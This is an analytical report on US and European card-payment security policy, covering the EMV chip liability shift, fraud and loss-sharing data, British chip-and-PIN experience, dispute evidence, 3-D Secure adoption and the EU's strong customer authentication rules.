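In June 2016, Visa (2016) cut its testing requirements, let merchants' banks certify terminals themselves and offered money to the companies that write terminal software. From July 2016 it also barred issuers from charging back counterfeit payments under $25, and from October it limited them to ten counterfeit chargebacks per card account. Both limits ran until April 2018.

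Visa expected these limits to reduce the number of counterfeit chargebacks by 40% but their value by only 15%. For the average merchant, the relief removed a lot of paperwork but left most of the incentive to adopt. Shops with small sales had less reason to adopt. Lemos quotes a payments executive as saying that a convenience store with an average sale of $6 saw no need to fight chargebacks. Under the $25 floor, such a store would have received hardly any.

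The ten-payment limit also gave issuers a reason to watch for fraud. An issuer that left a compromised account open could charge back only the first ten fraudulent payments and bore the loss on the rest.

Terminals kept spreading at about the same rate. Visa counted 1.2 million chip-ready locations in June 2016, with about 23,000 more each week. Its December total of 1.81 million implies about 22,000 a week over the second half of the year. If the relief slowed adoption or the easier testing sped it up, the effect is not visible in these figures, although the two may have cancelled out.

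### Fuel pumps

Fuel retailers got more time because pumps are complicated and expensive to convert. Visa originally gave them until October 2017, and the card networks later moved the date to October 2020. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that card issuers were meanwhile absorbing most of the losses from skimmers, which thieves hide in pumps to copy cards' magnetic stripes.

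In spring 2020 the networks postponed the shift again, to April 2021, because of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Assessing the impact of the EMV deadline for gas stations*, which the payments company Paysafe published five months after the change, confirms that it went ahead. The Kansas City Fed gives October 2020 as the effective date, but that was the deadline before the last postponement.

By mid-2020 about a third of pumps could read chips, according to a rough industry estimate in Digital Transactions' *‘Tens of Thousands of Dollars’ in Fraud for Operators That Don’t Upgrade*. Most of these belonged to well-known convenience-store chains. In a consultancy's example from the same article, a company with 12 stations would face about $17,300 a year in fraud at each station if it did not convert. A payments technology provider, which had an interest in a high figure, co-published that estimate.

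### The merchants' lawsuit

In March 2016 a Florida grocer, Milam's Market, and a liquor shop, Grove Liquors, sued the four networks and several banks. They said the shift had cost them more than $10,000 in chargebacks, enough to buy at least ten terminals. They later counted 220 chargebacks in nine months and blamed the shift for 212 of them, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*. They could not get certified quickly enough to stop the losses. Their lawyer called this an "intentional Catch 22" because the companies that benefited from the delay also controlled how long it lasted.

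The merchants brought a competition claim, alleging that the four networks had conspired to adopt nearly identical rules in the same month. If only one network had shifted liability, a merchant could have threatened to drop its cards or encouraged customers to pay with another brand, but merchants lost those options when all four acted together.

In 2011 a representative of a group of 50 large retailers, including Walmart and Best Buy, had made the opposite complaint, telling American Banker that separate announcements by individual networks would lead to "different rules and timetables". Merchants wanted a common technical standard and a say in the schedule, but the networks' joint deadline gave them only the common standard.

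The suit lasted ten years. Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025) reported that Visa agreed to pay $119.7 million and Mastercard $79.8 million. American Express had already settled for $20 million and Discover for $12.2 million, which brought the total to $231.7 million. The settlement covers chargebacks from October 2015 to September 2017. *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, by the merchants' counsel Robbins LLP, dates the final approval to April 2026.

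The case shows that competitors who agree on a liability shift run a legal risk that a government imposing the same rule would not. It does not establish that such an agreement is illegal, because the court never decided whether the networks had broken the law. The settlement total was small compared with the billions of dollars in liability that the merchants said the policy had moved to them, and it came long after most of them had bought terminals.

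### Countries that moved earlier

Adoption was often faster outside the US, and governments often backed it. The UK began its migration in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, according to Hayashi and colleagues. France announced a national rollout in 2003 and finished it by the end of 2006. Mexico began in 2006 and Canada in 2008. In 2018, chips handled 53.5% of card-present payments in the US. Digital Transactions put the share that year at 97.3% in western and northern Europe and 93.8% in Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean.

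The UK had both government pressure and a liability shift, so its record doesn't show that pressure works better than liability. Much of Europe also had a stronger reason to adopt chips because its telephone lines were slow and expensive. Fortune notes that some countries cut interchange fees to encourage merchants, so merchants there got something in return for the cost of their terminals.

In a student thesis, Gulbransen compares adoption dates across countries and finds that countries with high switching costs tended to convert later. The US, with its 12 million terminals, fits that pattern. But comparing whole countries cannot separate the effect of a liability rule from the effects of other differences between them.

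### Other explanations for US adoption

Criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013 and 56 million from Home Depot in 2014. Counterfeit losses on US credit cards had already grown from $1.65 billion in 2011 to $2.41 billion in 2013, partly because fraud had moved from Europe. Cooper and Zywicki consider this rise in fraud, and consumers' reaction to it, a primary reason for the move to chips. The breaches cannot explain the liability shift itself, because all four networks had announced their plans by the end of 2012, but they may well have made issuers and large retailers move faster. They also gave merchants a stronger incentive to prepare, since more stolen card numbers meant more counterfeit fraud to pay for if they didn't.

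Visa presented its 2011 announcement as preparation for paying by phone, and most new terminals could accept both chips and taps. Tapping became popular during the pandemic, when customers wanted to avoid touching terminals. That probably accounts for some of the rise in chips' share of card-present payments, from 63% in 2019 to over 93% in 2024. Tapping explains much less of the earlier growth, since chips had already passed half of these payments in 2018.

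Some merchants may have upgraded their terminals because they misunderstood the rule. The head of PayBright, a payments company, recalled in *EMV at 10* that sales agents cited a nonexistent "EMV mandate" to frighten merchants into upgrading and leasing terminals at exorbitant prices. Belief in a mandate may therefore explain some of the adoption that observers credit to the liability shift.

No study has cleanly isolated the effect of the US liability shift on adoption. Hayashi and colleagues compare chargebacks before and after the shift, which shows who bore the losses but not why merchants bought terminals. The effect is hard to isolate because the rule reached almost every merchant on the same day, leaving no similar group of unaffected merchants for comparison.

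Fuel stations come closest to a controlled comparison. Visa's *Time to Upgrade to EMV® at the Pump*, a leaflet from before the last postponement, reports that 84% of payments inside convenience stores used chips, compared with 6% at fuel pumps. Often the same company owned both, and the same drivers paid at both with the same cards. Merchants were already liable for counterfeit fraud inside the store, while issuers were still liable for it at the pump.

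This is the best evidence that the shift changed merchants' behaviour, but the gap of 78 percentage points overstates its effect. Pumps cost more to convert, which is why their deadline was later, and owners who knew the date had good reason to wait for it. Comparing chip use at pumps just before and after April 2021 would be a better test, because liability changed that month while the cost of converting a pump presumably did not.

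## What chip cards did to fraud and to who bore it

By 2019 most US shops accepted chip cards, but wide adoption does not prove that fraud fell. Gross fraud, the total that criminals take, must be distinguished from each party's losses, because a liability shift can raise merchants' losses on its first day without changing the total.

### Merchants' losses in the first year

The chargeback study by Hayashi and colleagues covers two twelve-month periods, one ending in September 2014 and the other from the day of the shift to September 2016. Merchant processors supplied totals for Visa and Mastercard payments made without a PIN. These processors handled a little over 20% of such payments nationally in the first period and about 30% in the second. The study defines a merchant's loss as the value of the chargebacks it received, minus those it successfully disputed.

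Merchants' fraud losses on card-present payments rose more than sixfold, from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points of sales. In the second period they lost 9.24 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and 0.02 on chip payments.

| Card-present payments | Loss rate before | Loss rate after | After, stripe only | Chip share of spending, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All merchants | 1.02 | 6.88 | 9.24 | 26% |
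| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 1.41 | 17.18 | 25.43 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 0.51 | 6.73 | 12.56 | 46% |
| Gas stations | 1.31 | 5.28 | 5.29 | 1% |
| Restaurants | 0.98 | 2.59 | 2.99 | 13% |
| Travel | 3.25 | 7.32 | 8.96 | 18% |

Department and grocery stores lost the most on magnetic-stripe payments and had also moved furthest to chips. This fits Cooper and Zywicki's argument that a liability shift lets merchants act on what they know about their own risk. But many of these stores belong to large chains, which could probably get terminals certified sooner.

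Merchants' losses on chip payments are as low as 0.02 mainly because issuers bear the fraud on those payments. Hayashi and colleagues cite Federal Reserve estimates of gross fraud for 2016. On credit cards, it was 12.2 basis points for chip payments and 16.0 for stripe payments, so the chip rate was about a quarter lower. On debit cards, it was 2.71 for chip and 5.86 for stripe, so the chip rate was about half as high. These gaps may partly reflect which shops had chip terminals.

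Gross fraud on stripe payments did not rise between the two periods, so Hayashi and colleagues attribute most of the increase in merchants' losses to the new rule. They see gas stations as a partial exception, because losses there quadrupled although liability at the pump had not shifted. They think criminals were probably exploiting the stripe while they still could. But their gas-station category also includes indoor tills, where liability had shifted, so some of the increase may be ordinary chargebacks.

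The study has other weaknesses. The two samples came from partly different processors, and online payments made up only 25% of spending in the second, compared with 44% nationally. Merchants' online fraud losses fell in the sample while online fraud rose in national figures, and Hayashi and colleagues attributed the fall to the sample. They expected the jump in card-present losses to fade as more merchants adopted chips.

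### Debit-card fraud from 2015 to 2023

Hayashi later tracked gross fraud on debit cards for the Kansas City Fed, using the Federal Reserve's survey of large issuers. The results differ sharply between two types of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, authorise a payment with one message and settle it with another. They share their infrastructure with credit cards, and their customers traditionally signed. Single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, do both in one message. They grew out of cash-machine networks, and their customers traditionally enter a PIN.

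| Fraud, in basis points of card-present spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen, dual-message | 1.6 | – | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen, single-message | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Six years after the shift, counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks was back where it had started, while on single-message networks it had roughly halved. The 8.0 for 2023 comes from the Kansas City Fed (2026). The other figures for that year follow from the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a statistical report on debit cards. It divides losses by all payments, including online ones, so they have to be divided again by the card-present share. For counterfeit fraud on single-message networks, that gives

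1.99 / 0.913 ≈ 2.2 basis points

Whether losses are divided by all spending or only by in-person spending matters a great deal for dual-message networks, where only 38% of spending was in person by 2023. This choice also explains why counterfeit losses on signature debit in 2015 can appear as 5.4 basis points in one place and 9.0 in another. The two figures agree if about 60% of the spending was in person.

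The survey does not split each issuer's payments into in-person and online, so Hayashi assumed that the industry-wide split applied. Hayashi also assumed that all fraud with lost or stolen cards was in-person fraud. The survey covers only issuers with at least $10 billion in assets, which account for over two-thirds of ordinary debit spending. The series leaves out credit cards.

A flat fraud rate after the shift doesn't prove that chips achieved nothing, because in-person fraud had been rising quickly before it. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) puts in-person credit card fraud at about 8.9 basis points in 2012 and 14.3 in 2015. Without chips, it might have kept rising. Still, counterfeit fraud in France and Australia was around 0.1 basis points in 2021, so the US was getting far less from chips than those countries were.

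The two types of network more likely diverged because of PINs than because of chips alone, since the same debit card usually works on both. A criminal who has copied a card's stripe but not its PIN can still make a payment that needs no PIN, and most such payments go over dual-message networks.

### Visa's larger falls

Visa (2019) gave a much more favourable account. The dollar value of counterfeit fraud at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade was 87% lower in the quarter ending March 2019 than in the quarter ending September 2015. It was 62% lower across all US merchants, and the overall card-present fraud rate fell 40%.

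The 87% figure is a poor measure of how chips affected fraud nationally, because it covers only locations where chip payments made up at least 75% of card-present spending. A criminal with a copied stripe would try to avoid those locations, so some of the fraud that disappeared there probably moved to shops with old terminals. The 62% figure avoids this problem because it includes both kinds of location.

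Even so, a 62% fall is hard to reconcile with a debit series that ends where it began. The difference between dollars and rates doesn't explain the gap, because card spending was growing, so a 62% fall in dollars would mean an even larger fall in the rate. Differences in coverage and dates may explain it better. Visa's figures include credit cards, cover only its own network, and stop in early 2019. Hayashi's dual-message rate also fell at first, by 27% between 2015 and 2017, before it climbed again. The two sets of figures could both be right if most of that climb came after March 2019, or if fraud fell much more on credit cards than on debit cards. The published figures are not detailed enough to show whether either happened.

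No one disputes that counterfeit card fraud fell early on. Gerdes and colleagues, whose survey covered credit and debit cards on all the general-purpose networks, found that it fell 14%, from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, while chips' share of in-person spending rose from 3.2% to 26.4%.

### Routes around the chip

US chip cards kept their magnetic stripe, so criminals could still skim it at cash machines, shop terminals and fuel pumps. A copied stripe works at any terminal without a chip reader, and sometimes at one with a chip reader if the terminal falls back to reading the stripe.

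Hayashi suggests that skimming may partly explain why counterfeit fraud rose again on dual-message networks. The timing fits poorly, because the data firm FICO recorded a large increase in skimmed cards in 2022 and 2023, whereas the counterfeit fraud rate on these networks rose before 2021 and fell afterwards. Hayashi responds that skimming may have begun to increase earlier than FICO's figures show.

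Merchants generally pay for fraud at old terminals, and issuers for fraud through fallback. In 2023, merchants bore about 57% of counterfeit losses on dual-message debit cards and issuers about 19%, according to the Federal Reserve. Old terminals therefore probably still accounted for more of these losses than fallback did.

Criminals could also get around the chip by using lost or stolen cards. A chip shows that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is its owner. Many countries added a PIN to check this. US credit cards and dual-message debit cards relied on a signature, and the networks dropped the signature requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on dual-message networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021, and Orrick's *Kansas City Fed reports shifts in debit card fraud trends* (2026) notes that it kept rising on both dual-message and single-message networks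 through 2023. By then, some single-message networks had begun to allow small payments without a PIN.

PINs seem to reduce fraud. Gerdes and colleagues put fraud in 2015 at 3.99 basis points for in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, against 12.78 for in-person payments without one. This comparison somewhat overstates the PIN's effect, because nearly all US credit-card payments fall in the second group and credit cards attract more fraud anyway. In the chargeback study, merchants on PIN debit networks had very few fraud chargebacks with or without a chip. This suggests that the chip added little once customers used a PIN, but those networks do not usually have a chargeback process, so issuers may have borne the losses instead.

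The largest opening was online, where a chip does nothing. The survey by Gerdes and colleagues shows the change in a single year:

| Card fraud, all general-purpose networks | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total (rounded separately) | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion |

Displacement from shops could explain at most about two-thirds of the increase in remote fraud, which grew by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion. The growth of online shopping explains part of the increase, but not all of the remainder, because fraud also rose as a share of online spending. Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years of data.

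In the US debit data, Hayashi (2025) found that the card-not-present fraud rate rose gradually over a decade, without the surge that many other countries saw straight after migrating to chip cards. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, states that chip cards shifted fraud from shops to remote payments. Online fraud made up 54.3% of debit-card fraud losses in 2023, when almost half of debit spending was online. Total fraud had reached 17.6 basis points, up from 7.8 in 2011. Chips may well have pushed some criminals online, but the growth of online shopping would have drawn many there anyway.

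### Displacement in Britain

Britain finished its move to "chip and PIN" in 2006, and the displacement there was quicker and easier to see. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) report in *EMV: Why Payment Systems Fail* that card-not-present fraud was low when the rollout began and made up more than half of British card fraud by its end.

Counterfeit fraud, which the chip was supposed to stop, also rose, and took five years to return to its earlier level. It rose because customers began entering PINs in shops. British customers had previously signed in shops and used their PINs only at cash machines, so a criminal who tampered with a shop terminal could not learn enough to withdraw cash. Now the terminal handled both the PIN and the card details, and most British cards held a copy of the magnetic stripe data on the chip. Criminals modified terminals on a large scale, recorded the PINs and stripe data,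 and made stripe cards that worked at cash machines. The industry had certified these terminals as tamper-resistant, but Anderson and Murdoch call the certification process seriously flawed.

A PIN therefore protects a stolen card but gives criminals something more valuable to steal, at least while cash machines still accept the stripe. Given the British figures, a security standard should not be judged by its first years, when old and new systems run side by side. The same caution applies to the US debit series, since many US terminals and cards were still in that mixed state.

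### Losses passed to cardholders

The US shift moved losses between issuers and merchants and left the rules for cardholders alone. Yet cardholders' share of debit-card fraud losses rose most of all, by the Federal Reserve's figures:

| Share of debit-card fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

These shares cover online fraud as well as fraud in shops, so they do not measure the effect of the chip rule. Merchants' share grew largely because more spending moved online, where merchants usually bear the loss. Prepaid cards also distort the total, because fraud on them reached 312.6 basis points and their holders bore more than half of it. On ordinary debit cards, cardholders bore about 14% of losses on dual-message networks and 21% on single-message ones, which is still a lot for people the law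 is supposed to protect.

In 2021, in-person fraud alone cost merchants on dual-message networks 7.9 basis points, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. The jump in merchants' losses on these networks had not faded, although Hayashi and colleagues had expected it to. On single-message networks, merchants' losses rose just after the shift but fell from 2017, along with fraud itself.

Federal rules cap a debit cardholder's loss at $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that their card is missing, and at $500 if they take longer. Cardholders who don't report a fraudulent payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that lists it may have to bear any later losses in full. These rules did not change between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi calls the rise in cardholders' losses "somewhat surprising" and suggests that more people may have reported fraud late or that issuers may have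 become stricter about refunds, but nobody has established which explanation is right. Hayashi (2026) found in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* that cardholders' loss rates were still rising in 2023, both online and in shops.

British banks charged merchants for disputed payments made without a PIN, which gave merchants a reason to install the new terminals. When the records showed that a PIN had been used, Anderson and Murdoch write, banks told the customer that "your chip was read and your PIN was used" and concluded that the customer must have been careless or complicit. The loss thus moved from the merchant to the customer, who had the least influence over the system's design.

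Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, cite the British Crime Survey for 2008/09, in which 44% of card-fraud victims did not get all their money back. British banks were therefore far from paying for all the fraud their systems let through. The survey does not show how many of these victims lost out because of a PIN record, or whether victims fared better before chips.

### Evidence in card disputes

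The British banks' argument would be fair if their records were always right, but Murdoch and Anderson list several ways a record can be wrong. A technical fault may cause a stripe payment to be logged as a chip-and-PIN payment, or a dishonest employee may issue a duplicate card. A bank may also have destroyed the data needed to check its decision.

Criminals can also produce a false record. In the "No-PIN attack", a thief places a small device between a stolen card and the terminal and types any PIN. The device makes the card process the payment as if the customer were signing, while the terminal registers a correct PIN. An issuer can often detect this by comparing the card's record of the payment with the terminal's, but in 2014 Anderson and Murdoch knew of only one British bank that was trying to do so.

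Sometimes the merchant makes the error. A thief stole one victim's card in Turkey, and the victim could not get a refund because the merchant had reported a payment with a PIN. The victim obtained the receipt, which showed that the thief had signed.

That victim was lucky that a paper record existed. A handwriting expert can usually expose a forged signature, but a correct PIN looks the same whoever types it. A customer who never disclosed the PIN has to prove that something did not happen, using logs the bank controls. With stripe cards, customers usually got the benefit of the doubt, because everyone knew the cards were easy to copy. A more secure card could therefore leave an honest victim worse off in a dispute.

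European law gave customers limited help. Under a 2005 draft of the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank's record of a payment would not by itself be enough to prove that the customer had authorised it or acted with gross negligence. In the version that passed in 2007, the record was "not necessarily" enough, so a court could decide that it was. Murdoch and Anderson connect the change to lobbying by banks. They quote a 2002 submission in which Barclays defended contracts that treated its own records as conclusive except for obvious errors, though this does not show that the submission caused the change.

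Murdoch and Anderson conclude that designers should build and test a system's means of producing evidence as carefully as its other functions. They propose five principles:

- Banks should keep the full payment data and be able to disclose it, along with the keys needed to verify it.
- Designers should test the procedures that police, lawyers and expert witnesses will follow.
- The parts of the system on which the evidence depends should have a public specification.
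- An attack that defeats the payment system should not also defeat the evidence.
- Independent experts appointed by the regulator should review the forensic procedures, and opposing experts should be able to repeat them.

The fourth is the hardest to meet with ordinary payment logs. A fraudulent payment that went through has already passed the system's checks, so running them again adds little. Murdoch and Anderson suggest that each card keep its own log, protected by keys that aren't used for payments, with a copy at the bank in case the card is lost. An investigator would open the log only in a dispute. A single issuer could introduce this without replacing its cards or waiting for anyone else.

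They also argue that whoever designs and maintains a payment system must pay when it fails. The British banks had chosen the technology and kept the records, but they could use those records to pass the cost of a failure to the customer. The same could happen if a rule assigned losses according to provenance marks, because the company that controls a detector could be the only one able to check its result.

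## Online card authentication: a liability reward in the US, a mandate in Europe

Merchants already bore most of the fraud losses from online purchases, which chips do not protect. The card networks therefore could not threaten to shift those losses onto merchants, as they later did in shops, and could only offer to take them away. They did this through 3-D Secure, a system in which the issuer verifies the buyer during an online purchase and bears the loss if the purchase still turns out to be fraudulent.

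### How the check works

The name 3-D Secure refers to three domains: the issuer, the merchant with its bank, and the network that connects them. After the buyer enters a card number, the merchant's software sends details of the purchase through the card network to the issuer. In the original version, the issuer then asked for a password the cardholder had set up beforehand. Many issuers now send a single-use code to the cardholder's phone or ask for approval in a banking app. An issuer can also use the purchase details to accept the purchase without asking the buyer for anything, which the industry calls frictionless authentication.

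The issuer can make this check more easily than the merchant because it knows the cardholder, who may be a stranger to the merchant. Yet Hayashi and colleagues observe that many US issuers did little to verify online buyers, partly because merchants bore most of the fraud losses. An issuer that took part became responsible for fraud on the purchases it verified and earned a lower interchange fee on some of them. It could hope for less fraud overall and fewer chargebacks to process, but it bore most of the cost of the merchant's reward.

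### Why US merchants declined the reward

3-D Secure has been available in the US since 2003. Visa offered merchants the liability shift, and Mastercard joined it in 2011, but in 2013 surveys only 3% to 21% of merchants used 3-D Secure. Fraud was a real expense for merchants. In a survey of US and Canadian online merchants, issuers charged back 38.7 basis points of 2013 sales as fraudulent. Merchants successfully disputed 41% of these chargebacks, which left a loss of about 22 basis points.

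Merchants objected to the extra step at the checkout. The payments company Adyen found that US buyers abandoned over 40% of purchases that went through 3-D Secure, whereas the figure in France was about 14%. Some of those buyers were presumably criminals, and others would have given up anyway, but a merchant does not need to lose many genuine customers before the check costs more than it saves. Suppose a shop keeps 10% of each sale as profit, and 3-D Secure removes its entire fraud loss of 22 basis points, or $22 on every $10,000 of sales. The shop is worse off if the check drives away more than

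$22 / 0.10 = $220

of those sales, which is 2.2%. Merchants also refunded 51.3 basis points to customers who reported unauthorised payments to them directly. Even if 3-D Secure had prevented all of those too, the break-even point would have risen only to about 7%.

### The two-merchant game

Hayashi and colleagues model the problem as a game between two competing online merchants. Adopting 3-D Secure saves a merchant 2 in fraud, but the merchant loses 3 in sales to its rival if the rival does not adopt. The table shows each merchant's gain or loss compared with the case where neither adopts, with merchant 1's result listed first.

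| Saving of 2 | Merchant 2 does not adopt | Merchant 2 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant 1 does not adopt | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Merchant 1 adopts | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Merchant 1 does better by staying out, whatever its rival does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the rival stays out, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival adopts. Merchant 2 faces the same payoffs, so neither adopts, although each would gain 2 if both did. An informal agreement to adopt together would not hold, because each merchant could gain by breaking it.

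Now suppose the saving rises to 4, because more issuers take part or because they take over the liability.

| Saving of 4 | Merchant 2 does not adopt | Merchant 2 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant 1 does not adopt | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Merchant 1 adopts | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

Adopting now gives a merchant a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if its rival stays out, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival adopts, so both merchants adopt.

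More generally, let s be the saving and d the sales that move to a rival. Against a rival that stays out, adopting brings s − d instead of 0. Against a rival that adopts, it brings s instead of d. In both cases the merchant adopts only if

s > d

If the saving is positive but smaller than d, both merchants would gain from joint adoption and neither adopts.

The first version of the game assumes that few issuers take part and that merchants get no liability shift. But Visa and Mastercard were both offering the shift in the US by 2011, and most merchants still did not take part, probably because the saving was smaller than the sales they risked losing. Low participation by issuers may have contributed, though the card networks did not publish how many had joined. A liability reward therefore fails when customers can leave for a less demanding rival and their business is worth more than the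 reward. AI developers also fear losing customers this way if they mark their output.

The game leaves out buyers who would rather not buy than go through the check. Merchants lose those sales even when they all adopt. The game also gives merchants only two options, which Levitin, in a published comment on the paper, listed among the assumptions that fit payments badly. Real merchants can use 3-D Secure for some purchases and skip it for others.

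### France and Britain before the mandate

In France the central bank took the lead. Its payment-card observatory tracked the growth of online fraud, studied possible remedies and surveyed cardholders. It then worked with issuers and merchants to reduce abandoned purchases, but let issuers and card networks choose their own technology. From 2008, a significant number of issuers accepted the fraud loss when a merchant used 3-D Secure.

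By 2013, 95% of French cardholders had access to stronger authentication. About 43% of online merchants used it, and it covered nearly 30% of online sales by value. The fraud rate on internet payments fell steadily from 2009 and reached 0.29% in 2013. The observatory changed its method that year, which lowered the figure, but a rough adjustment by Hayashi and colleagues still shows a decline.

British public authorities had little involvement. Merchants' banks gave merchants incentives to adopt 3-D Secure and to encourage cardholders to enrol. Card networks and issuers also added software that estimated the risk of each purchase, and let merchants choose the level of risk that triggered a password request. Below that level, buyers saw no extra step and merchants still did not have to pay for fraud. In the game, this reduced the sales at risk without reducing the saving.

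Nearly 70% of UK merchants used 3-D Secure in 2013, and available figures suggest that online fraud rates had fallen since 2009. Adyen found that British shoppers were more likely to complete a purchase if the merchant used the system, perhaps because they had come to see the check as a sign of safety. US merchants could also skip the check for a familiar customer, but then they lost the guarantee on that purchase.

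Online fraud had risen sharply in both the US and Britain after the move to chips, which gave everyone a reason to act, so neither country's experience isolates the effect of coordination or of the banks' incentives. Issuers in both countries also accepted liability, so the reward may have been necessary, but it was not enough in the US. Some British issuers then passed the loss on to cardholders. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms for its version of the system made cardholders financially responsible for every use of it, much as banks had used PIN records against customers over purchases in shops.

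### The EU's authentication rule

European regulators later made the check compulsory. The revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued the technical standards in 2018, in cooperation with the European Central Bank (ECB). The EBA (2025) dates the requirement itself to 2020.

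The duty falls on payment service providers, mainly banks, and not directly on shops. The provider must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a PIN; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, so a criminal who captures it cannot use it for a different purchase. Online card payments usually meet the rule through 3-D Secure.

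In the two-merchant game, this kind of mandate removes the option of staying out. A buyer who dislikes the check can't avoid it by going to another European shop, unless an exemption applies there. Providers may skip authentication for:

- contactless payments in shops and small online payments, within limits on their number or total value
- fares and parking fees at unattended terminals
- payments to a recipient on the payer's list of trusted recipients, and repeats of a recurring payment
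- transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same provider, and business payments through secure corporate systems
- online payments of up to €500 that a provider with a low fraud rate judges to be low-risk

The rule does not cover mail and telephone orders or payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement. It may also not apply when the payer's or the merchant's payment provider is outside the EEA.

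A provider that uses an exemption assumes liability for any unauthorised payment, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. The mandate therefore includes a liability rule. A provider that trusts its own fraud screening can let customers skip the check, but it pays if the screening fails.

Australia combines the liability reward and the mandate in a different way. Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026) describes an Australian rule, in force since 2019, that requires authentication only after a merchant's fraud rate has exceeded a set level for two consecutive quarters. Merchants with little fraud can avoid the cost, as the corner sandwich shop could under the chip-card shift.

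In 2024, payers authenticated 64% of the value of electronic payments with EEA-issued cards but only 40% of their number, mainly because many small contactless payments are exempt. Among remote card payments without authentication, providers exempted 29% as low-risk, classed 22% as initiated by the merchant, and reported another 26% as outside the authentication rule. The EBA and ECB think the 26% share is high enough to investigate whether providers are applying the rule correctly.

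### Fraud with and without authentication

Within the EEA, the 2024 fraud rate on card payments was twice as high without authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the EEA, it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

These comparisons are not randomized. Providers exempt some payments because they look safe, which makes authentication seem less effective than it is. For credit transfers, this selection is strong enough that authenticated transfers have the higher fraud rate. Many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through corporate systems, where criminals have little to gain. Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of authentication if criminals seek out exempt payments, as the EBA believes they often do.

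The card figures also combine in-person and remote payments, although fraud was 0.091% of remote card spending in 2024 and only 0.007% of in-person spending. The EBA and ECB note that most types of exempt remote payment had more fraud than the 0.033% average for all card payments, but the remote average is a fairer comparison. Payments exempted as low-risk had fraud rates of 0.08% to 0.09%, so screening seems to have kept them close to the remote average. Payments initiated by merchants had higher rates, of 0.12% to 0.15%.

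The EBA and ECB report that the card fraud rate was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA than on domestic payments. They suggest this may be because authentication isn't required there. But fraud is also higher on cross-border payments within the EEA, where the requirement applies. The table combines their rounded shares of fraud with their finding that the fraud rate on all cross-border payments was just over seven times the domestic rate. The shares of spending and the fraud rate on cross-border payments within the EEA are estimates derived from those figures.

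| Recipient's location | Share of card spending | Share of card fraud | Fraud rate (domestic = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country | about 75% | 30% | 1 |
| Elsewhere in the EEA | about 21% | 40% | about 5 |
| Outside the EEA | about 4% | 30% | 17 |

The fraud rate outside the EEA was therefore about three and a half times the rate on cross-border payments within it. This ratio is a better guide than 17 to what the rule might achieve, but it is still rough, because even authenticated payments had much higher fraud rates outside the EEA. Something other than authentication must explain part of the gap.

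The EBA credits the 2020 requirement with helping to reduce fraud. This is plausible, but the report's figures begin in 2022, so they can't be used to compare fraud before and after the rule.

### Scams that pass the check

Authentication shows that the right customer approved a payment, but criminals can trick the customer into approving it, for example by posing as someone the customer trusts or by building a relationship over social networks. Such deception accounted for 74% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Total credit-transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, so losses through deception must have risen from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly. Customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses.

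Deception is much less common in card fraud, where it accounted for about 9% of the value of remote fraud, compared with 56% for stolen card details. The figures do not prove that authentication drove criminals towards deception, which might have grown anyway as social networks made victims easier to reach. Still, a stronger check on the payer's identity does little against a criminal who tricks the real payer into passing it.

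The EU has agreed on the text of a new payment services regulation to replace PSD2's rules. The law firm Dudkowiak expects most of it to apply from 2028 and the provisions on verifying a payment's recipient to apply six months later.

### US use since 2013

The US still has no rule requiring 3-D Secure. Digital Transactions' *3-D Secure Use Drives Down CNP Fraud Rates, Report Finds* describes a study by the consulting firm Datos Insights, with data up to mid-2023. Merchants in North America used the system for an average of 2.7% of card-not-present payments, compared with 25% to 50% in markets that require it. The 2013 surveys counted merchants rather than payments, so the 2.7% figure does not show that use has fallen since then. Outseer, a fraud-prevention company with an interest in wider use of 3-D Secure, sponsored the study.

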